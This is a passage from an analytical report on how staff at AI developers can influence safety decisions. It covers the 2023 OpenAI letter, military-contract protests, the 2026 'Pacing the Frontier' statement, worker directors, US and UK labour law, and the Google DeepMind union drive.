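OpenAI's staff have faced something like this choice. The directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, and Altman was back within days.

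OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that the deal would probably collapse without Altman. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimates that an engineer with two years at the company had about $8 million to sell. After Altman returned, OpenAI went ahead with the sale and gave staff an extra month to decide (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023)). According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), many signers of the open letter apparently had little wish to work at Microsoft, partly because it might have cost them money, and used the threat to go there as a bargaining chip.

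Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The directors had told staff very little about their reasons, and an employee whose colleagues had nearly all signed would have found it awkward to refuse. Many people also feared for the company. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted to dismiss Altman and had written a memo to the board accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Fortune (2026), he testified in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

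Whatever their mix of motives, the staff used their power against the only body that could overrule the chief executive. A mine's safety committee has never faced miners who would walk out to save the manager. Most of the protections proposed for safety staff depend on a board that can overrule the chief executive, since a head of safety who reports to the board is only as secure as the board is.

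According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen there. Its trust does have stronger legal control over the board. But no class of shares can stop employees from leaving, and trustees whose directors removed a popular chief executive might face a similar letter.

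Microsoft and the venture capital firms also wanted Altman back in 2023, so it is hard to say whether the staff letter would have worked if these investors had opposed it.

### Protests over military contracts

Disputes over military work are a better test because staff have opposed a source of revenue. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Palantir took over the work, so the protest changed what Google did without stopping the project.

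The protests of 2026 had less effect. Early in the year, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to reject all classified work. Both companies later agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for "any lawful use", according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

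Anthropic's leaders refused similar terms, and the government named the company a supply chain risk. There is no sign that staff had to force the refusal on them.

Google's staff may have had more influence in 2018 because the company cared less about military revenue then, or because fewer rivals were ready to take work it turned down. By 2026 they also knew they could be fired for protesting, since Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 who objected to a contract with the Israeli government. Whatever the reason, the signatures of several hundred scarce, well-paid staff did not change the decision. Google DeepMind's British staff voted in May to unionise, partly because of the military work.

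### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to work with other countries on ways to control the speed of AI development once AI systems do much of the research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

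A copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, 533 of them from Anthropic. Within a week there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). An analysis quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the share of employees who signed at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, compared with the 97% of OpenAI employees who signed for Altman in 2023. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI has since grown more than tenfold and the 2023 signers thought their company might vanish within days.

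Signing in 2026 also carried little risk for most people, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers still stayed anonymous, so some may have expected trouble. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed by name, although he had testified in May that his shares were worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar (2026)), so a large holding doesn't always prevent someone from supporting a slower pace in principle. Achiam added that he hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

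The signers went to the government because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, even though every developer might be better off if all of them slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Staff who force a delay at their own company may therefore only change which company launches first.

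Mines have had a milder version of this problem, because a mine that spends more on roof supports has to compete with mines that spend less. Inspection laws that cover every mine reduce that disadvantage, and the signers want something comparable for AI. Their argument can also become an excuse for waiting. thezvi supports the statement but thinks developers invest far too little in alignment and safety, and that each would benefit from doing more even if the others didn't.

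### Worker directors and worker owners

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies give their employees more formal power, and cites Germany as an example. Employees there choose a third of the supervisory board at most companies with more than 500 workers and half at those with more than 2,000, though the shareholders' side can break a tie.

*Labor in the Boardroom*, by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), uses a sudden change in German law to study the effects of worker directors. Until August 1994, most stock corporations, even small ones, had to give workers a third of board seats. Parliament then exempted small corporations founded after that date, but not older ones. Comparing corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the change comes close to an experiment. Worker directors had no effect on wages or on the division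 of income between workers and owners, and investment was, if anything, higher.

Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found similarly small effects in Finland after a 1991 law gave workers at larger firms a right to representation. Productivity rose slightly, and interviews suggested that the representatives mainly helped staff and managers share information.

Neither study measured danger to the public, but they suggest that a minority of board seats brings little power. Workers who can't raise their own wages from the boardroom would probably struggle to stop a product launch. Better information could still be valuable at a developer whose directors otherwise hear about risk mainly from executives.

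Volkswagen is a discouraging example of worker representation. Employees' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board when US regulators revealed in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The worker directors may well have known nothing about it, but having them on the board did not bring it to light, and the workers they represented depended on car sales for their jobs. However, Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols (2019) found that German companies with stronger worker representation were more likely to set concrete targets for reducing pollution. That is only a correlation, and companies may miss their targets.

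Employee ownership has clearer effects on risk. Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck (2006) found that listed American companies in which workers held a sizeable block of voting shares took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets and grew more slowly than other companies. Such caution makes sense for people whose wages and savings depend on the same employer.

Options can have the opposite effect, because their holders gain if the share price rises but lose nothing more once it falls below their purchase price. Xin Chang and colleagues (2015) found that companies that gave options to ordinary employees innovated more, mainly because the options encouraged risk-taking. Anthropic's staff can buy shares at an average price of $2.91, so far below the $83 offer price that their options now behave almost like ordinary shares. Recent employees with higher purchase prices have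 more reason to take risks.

In these studies, risk means how much a company's results vary, which can be different from danger to outsiders. Cautious worker owners might avoid an expensive new project and still oppose a delay that would let a rival catch up. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it listed in 2021, but one company's experience can't settle the question. Even the Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to make a lot of money.

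### Will staff power last?

Lovely argues that AI workers' power is near its peak, because researchers are building systems that will replace them. The Brookings piece predicts that their power will grow as the technology becomes more powerful. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will still need many researchers.

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* offer some evidence for Lovely's view. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first main stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, another Anthropic researcher, no longer writes code and thinks the trend could lead to AI development with almost no human input. If it does, a walkout that would have halted a project in 2023 might only slow one in a few years.

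Companies are still hiring quickly, however. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so it evidently still needs people. Automation could also make the few who direct the research harder to replace for a time. This would concentrate power in a small group, probably the people closest to the company's leaders, and would do little to help an evaluator whose tests a model can now run.

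Lovely is therefore probably right about most staff, including most safety staff, although nobody knows whether their bargaining power will stay at its peak for months or years. Their shares won't make up for losing it, since at Anthropic those shares carry few votes. Protections that don't depend on staff being hard to replace would last longer. For example, a German employer needs the works council's consent to remove a workplace safety specialist, even though it could find another fairly easily.

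## Could a union or safety committee protect safety work at an AI developer?

Most frontier developers are American, and American workers have no works council whose consent their employer must get. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 does protect concerted activity, which is action workers take together over their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, can order a company to rehire a worker it dismissed for concerted activity and pay the lost wages, but it can't fine the company.

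### What two employees can do together

In January 1959, seven machinists in Baltimore walked out of a freezing workshop. They had no union, and their employer dismissed them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the National Labor Relations Act protected them because they had acted together to protest the cold. The same protection covers software engineers and research scientists, though not independent contractors.

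An employee who complains only on her own behalf usually has no protection under this act. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical evaluator with a launch on Thursday, and a colleague ask for a third tester and another week because they have both been working until midnight. The company may not punish them for asking, because the request concerns their workload. If they ask for a postponement because the model could help criminals, they probably have no protection, since that danger is to the public.

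Two cases involving nurses suggest that US labour law is more likely to protect staff who complain about their own working conditions than staff who complain on behalf of others. In 1980 a federal appeals court protected a nurse whom a New York hospital had dismissed for helping to write a report to its accreditors, which complained about short staffing among other things. In 2004 the labour board refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because it found that they had acted out of concern for the patients. AI safety staff face the same difficulty, because their job is to protect other people.

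Public criticism is even riskier. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians in North Carolina who, during a dispute with their station, handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning the dispute. Evaluators who publicly called their employer's model dangerous would be in a similar position. They would have a better case if they protested against the dismissal of two colleagues for reporting the danger and asked for fair rules on dismissal.

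The act also requires a company to bargain, but only with a union that most of the workers concerned have chosen, and only about pay, hours and other conditions of employment. The company must negotiate in good faith but doesn't have to agree. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business. For similar reasons, a company probably doesn't have to bargain over a decision to release a product. The answers in the table are predictions based on cases about other kinds of workers.

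| What staff ask for together | May the company punish them for asking? | Must it bargain over this with a recognised union? |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause and a hearing before any dismissal | No | Yes |
| Enough evaluators to do the tests in normal hours | No | Yes, at least over workload |
| Protection for reporting dangers | No | Yes, as a rule on discipline |
| Computing power for tests | Probably not, if they need it to do their jobs | Unclear, since it is also a budget decision |
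| Limits on AI taking over researchers' jobs | No | At least over the effects on staff |
| Not releasing a particular model | Probably yes | No |

### When researchers count as managers

The act excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others using their own judgment. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that this probably rules out anyone who leads a team. A commenter correctly replies that a team lead isn't automatically a supervisor. The test depends on what authority the person has.

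A less obvious exclusion comes from *NLRB v. Yeshiva University*. Yeshiva refused to bargain with a union of its full-time professors, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled for the university 5–4. The professors decided which courses to offer, how to teach and grade them, and which students to admit. The Court reasoned that people who decide what a business sells, on what terms and to whom are managers, whom the act doesn't protect.

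The Court added that professionals don't become managers just by using expert judgment on work their employer assigns. An evaluator who tests a model and reports the results is therefore probably an employee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer almost certainly isn't, because that officer shares the decision on risk and deployment with the chief executive.

This creates a problem for consent rights, because a company that lets its evaluators decide jointly whether a model goes on sale gives them the kind of control that led Yeshiva's professors to lose their protection. Advice is safer. In a 2014 case about another university, the board held that professors count as managers only if they actually control decisions or make recommendations that the administration almost always follows. So American labour law protects safety staff best when the company is free to ignore their advice. A developer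 could reduce the problem by giving the veto to one senior person, whose security comes from a contract or charter, and leaving the other evaluators as ordinary employees.

### Committees that a company may not set up

In the 1930s, many American employers set up staff associations they controlled to keep real unions out. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act therefore prohibits a company from dominating a labour organisation or giving it financial support. The act defines a labour organisation broadly, to include any committee with employee members that exists, even partly, to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions.

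The labour board applied this rule to Electromation, an electrical parts maker in Indiana with about 200 workers and no union. After staff complained about changes to pay and bonuses, managers created five "action committees" in early 1989, on subjects including absenteeism, smoking and pay. Managers decided what each committee would discuss and how many employees could join, and they also sat on the committees. In 1992 the board ruled that these were labour organisations under the company's control and ordered the company to disband them. A federal appeals court agreed in 1994.

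Safety committees aren't exempt. In 1993 the board ruled against the chemical company DuPont over several committees at a New Jersey plant, most of them on safety. Managers sat on each committee and could block any proposal because decisions required consensus. Congress passed a bill in 1996 to allow more of these committees, but President Clinton vetoed it.

A frontier developer that wants a safety committee still has several lawful choices:

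- Staff can create and run the committee themselves. Managers may meet it during paid hours but may not fund it or choose its members.
- The company can run sessions that only gather information and ideas. The board accepted DuPont's safety conferences, where employees shared suggestions without making proposals as a group.
- The committee can have the power to decide. In 2001 the board approved seven committees at a can factory in Texas because managers had delegated real decisions to them, including some on safety, so they weren't negotiating with management.
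- The committee can stay away from working conditions and consider only what a model might do to the public.

The National Labor Relations Act covers working conditions, so it doesn't protect a protest against a launch, but it also doesn't stop a company from setting up a panel of its own staff to assess whether a model could help make a toxin. If the panel starts negotiating over the evaluators' hours or a colleague's dismissal, it may become an unlawful company union. If it can block releases, its members may count as managers under *Yeshiva*, and the act doesn't protect managers. A developer could lawfully give a panel a veto, but the members would need protection from another source.

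### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have come closer to a recognised union than those at any other frontier developer. In May 2026, 98% of voting members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there backed a request for recognition. Google objected, fairly, that this wasn't a vote of the whole staff. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the request covered about 1,000 people tied to the London office and asked Google to recognise both the CWU and another union, Unite.

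The workers wanted Google to restore its old promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. According to Lovely, some considered "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that would significantly improve Google's models but keep making minor updates to avoid detection. That would be risky because British law generally removes unfair dismissal protection from people who take part in industrial action that their union hasn't organised.

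Google replied on 19 May, refusing voluntary recognition but agreeing to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks were initially limited to 20 working days, but the two sides could extend them, Reuters reported. If such talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can order an employer to recognise the union.

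The same two unions had earlier sought recognition at another part of the company, Google UK Limited. The Central Arbitration Committee published a case page on their application, *CAC Outcome* (2025), on 21 November 2025. The unions had campaigned at Google UK over layoffs, pay and grievance procedures, and their petition for recognition covered pay, hours and holidays. The application evidently didn't bring recognition quickly, because Google said in May 2026 that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union.

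*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December 2026, DeepMind staff expected a union recognition ballot soon in a group of 1,200. Since 6 April 2026, a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast to win such a ballot. Before then, it also needed support from 40% of all the workers. If half of the 1,200 vote, as the organisers hope, 301 votes would be enough, compared with 480 under the old rule.

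A vote for union recognition at DeepMind is far from certain. Staff at Rockstar Games in Britain, who make the Grand Theft Auto series, voted 75.3% against recognition on a turnout of 93.2% in a ballot that ended on 26 November, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Some of DeepMind's staff, who haven't all voted yet, may also like their jobs and distrust a union.

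Recognition might also deliver much less than the organisers want. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers argue the union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. British law largely supports them, since an order from the committee requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, though the two sides may agree to cover more. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the allocation of work and disciplinary matters among the subjects that collective bargaining can include, so an agreement could contain a right to refuse certain projects if Google accepted it. Such agreements are also usually binding "in honour only", so neither side can enforce them in court.

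A right to refuse would let a safety researcher decline to help train a model they thought was dangerous without losing their job. Google could still give the work to a colleague. An ethics body could achieve more, but the independent ethics board Google agreed to when it bought DeepMind in 2014 met only once, in 2015.

So far the drive may have had more effect through publicity than through bargaining. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union and then resigned over military work, published DeepMind's employment contract, which bans researchers for life from criticising the company. DeepMind is now considering amending the clause in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn, who writes sympathetically about the organisers.

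### Alexander's case for organising

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that American AI staff should organise without seeking official recognition. He thinks two employees who put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would have enough legal protection to begin, and that a softer name such as "research council" would work as well. He thinks the law matters little anyway, because a company can't easily replace a dozen leading researchers who threaten to leave.

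He points out that many safety demands also concern the workplace. They include whistleblower protection, staffing of safety teams and limits on automating AI research, which would also take researchers' jobs. Staff who went on strike over other dangers would lose their legal protection, but he expects the cost and bad publicity would deter a company from dismissing dozens of them.

The most original part of Alexander's argument is about competition between companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell researchers to build a "looped" model, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. If the researchers object, the managers can answer that Anthropic will build one first. The researchers could then ask an organised group at Anthropic whether it would strike if its own company did so. If the answer is yes, neither company has to fear that the other will build one first. Alexander concedes that Meta or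 a Chinese developer could still go ahead, but he thinks such a deal could become an industry standard or a starting point for government action.

Organised staff could also hold companies to existing promises, for example by setting a deadline for giving outside evaluators the access that executives promised in September 2026. Alexander thinks this would help even a company whose staff trust its leaders, because outsiders have more reason to believe a promise when someone inside will object if the company breaks it.

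The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff has begun some of this work. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. Alexander says the coalition is already supporting interested employees and looking at ways to do more.

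### Where organising could fail

The researchers Alexander sees as having the most leverage are also the most likely to have little legal protection, because people who lead teams or choose research directions may be supervisors or managers. That may not matter while companies are desperate to keep them. But Google dismissed about 50 protesters in 2024 despite the publicity, and OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety researchers in October 2026. Neither case involved dozens of leading model builders, so neither disproves his argument, but both suggest that bad press alone isn't much of a deterrent.

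Strikes are also risky because, under a 1938 Supreme Court ruling, a company may hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions, and the strikers must then wait for a vacancy. Many AI researchers also depend on work visas or hold unvested shares. *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests a public pledge to resign if the company crosses agreed red lines, with a third party keeping the names secret and reporting only the number of signatories. It predicts that a hostile employer would look for loopholes in the red lines. A company's own leaders could still use the pledge to show investors that a reckless launch could lead to resignations.

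Most staff at a developer aren't safety staff, and a union has to pursue what its members want. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees formed in 2021, is campaigning for job security first, including better exit terms and protections for colleagues on visas. One member told Bansal (2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*) that "more powerful demands" could come later. A company-wide union at OpenAI in November 2023 would presumably have supported the chief executive against the board, as nearly all the staff did. American law allows a smaller group with shared interests, such as the evaluators, to seek recognition separately. Their union would stay focused on safety work, but the company could replace a few dozen evaluators more easily than its whole research staff.

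Antitrust law may be the greatest obstacle to agreements across companies. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI and Anthropic both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to slow down. Unions are exempt from antitrust law when they act in their own interest and don't combine with businesses. But in a 1965 coal mining case, the Supreme Court held that a union can lose the exemption by agreeing with one group of employers on terms to impose on their competitors.

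Alexander's looped-model pact would carry the least legal risk if researchers at both companies devised it themselves and tied it to their own jobs. The risk would be greatest if the two chief executives quietly wanted the pact and used their staff to arrange it, though it would also be most likely to succeed then. Alexander admits his example may be borderline legal, but he expects any penalty to be weak and any court case to take too long to matter. That seems too relaxed, because a company that loses a private antitrust suit owes three times the damage it caused, and organisers could face years of legal bills.

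A developer could also respond by restricting a new training method to a small team it trusts, so that nobody in the union learns of it. The pact with a rival's staff has the same weakness at both companies, since each group can report only what its own members see. Secrecy would slow the company's research, because engineers who can't discuss a method can't improve it together. A company might accept slower research on its most valuable designs, which are also the ones safety staff would most want to examine.

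### A union, a committee and a council compared

American employers must give a recognised union information relevant to bargaining, though they can protect sensitive material. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a union's request for the questions and answers from an electricity company's aptitude tests. The company feared that the tests would leak and offered to show them to a psychologist chosen by the union, which the Court found sufficient. AI evaluators and their employer could use the same arrangement for test results. The duty to share information would cover material on workload or a disputed dismissal, but probably not the test results for a model that the company wants to launch.

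Unions are strongest at protecting workers from unfair dismissal and discipline. Most American union contracts allow dismissal only for just cause and let an arbitrator settle disputes. Members can also insist on having a union representative at any interview that could lead to discipline, a right that workers without a union currently lack. When OpenAI's security staff questioned the three researchers whom the company later dismissed, a representative could have asked which rule they had supposedly broken and recorded the answer. In Britain, workers can bring a union official to a disciplinary hearing even if their employer doesn't recognise the union.

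In the table, an "elected safety committee" is a committee that the safety staff elect and that gets its powers from the company's charter. An "informal staff council" is any group of employees who act together without recognition, as Alexander proposes. Swedish and German law give worker representatives powers that a company can't take away, but no American federal law does the same for an AI developer's staff.

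| | Recognised union | Elected safety committee | Informal staff council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None over releases unless the company agrees | Can include a veto over releases | None, though members can threaten to stop work |
| Inspection | Information relevant to bargaining | Can include test results and logs | What members see in their own jobs |
| Standing | Just cause and an arbitrator, if the contract includes them | The charter's rules, and labour law for members who aren't managers | Labour law, if the demand concerns working conditions |
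| Main weakness | Most members may care more about pay and jobs | The company can rewrite the charter | It depends on staff being hard to replace |

An informal council is the quickest to start and can win some concessions. In 2026, more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that recorded their computer use to train AI. Managers gave up very little, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, reports that staff pressure made OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, retreat.

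A committee could do the most for Ines before Thursday, because it could open the logs and refuse the launch. It would also be the easiest to abolish, since the company created it. A union contract could solve this by guaranteeing the committee's powers and its members' job security in terms the company can't change alone while the contract lasts. American coal miners' safety committees can clear a dangerous area under a contract of this kind. The evaluators would first have to win union recognition and then persuade the company to agree to a launch veto, which the law wouldn't require it even to discuss.
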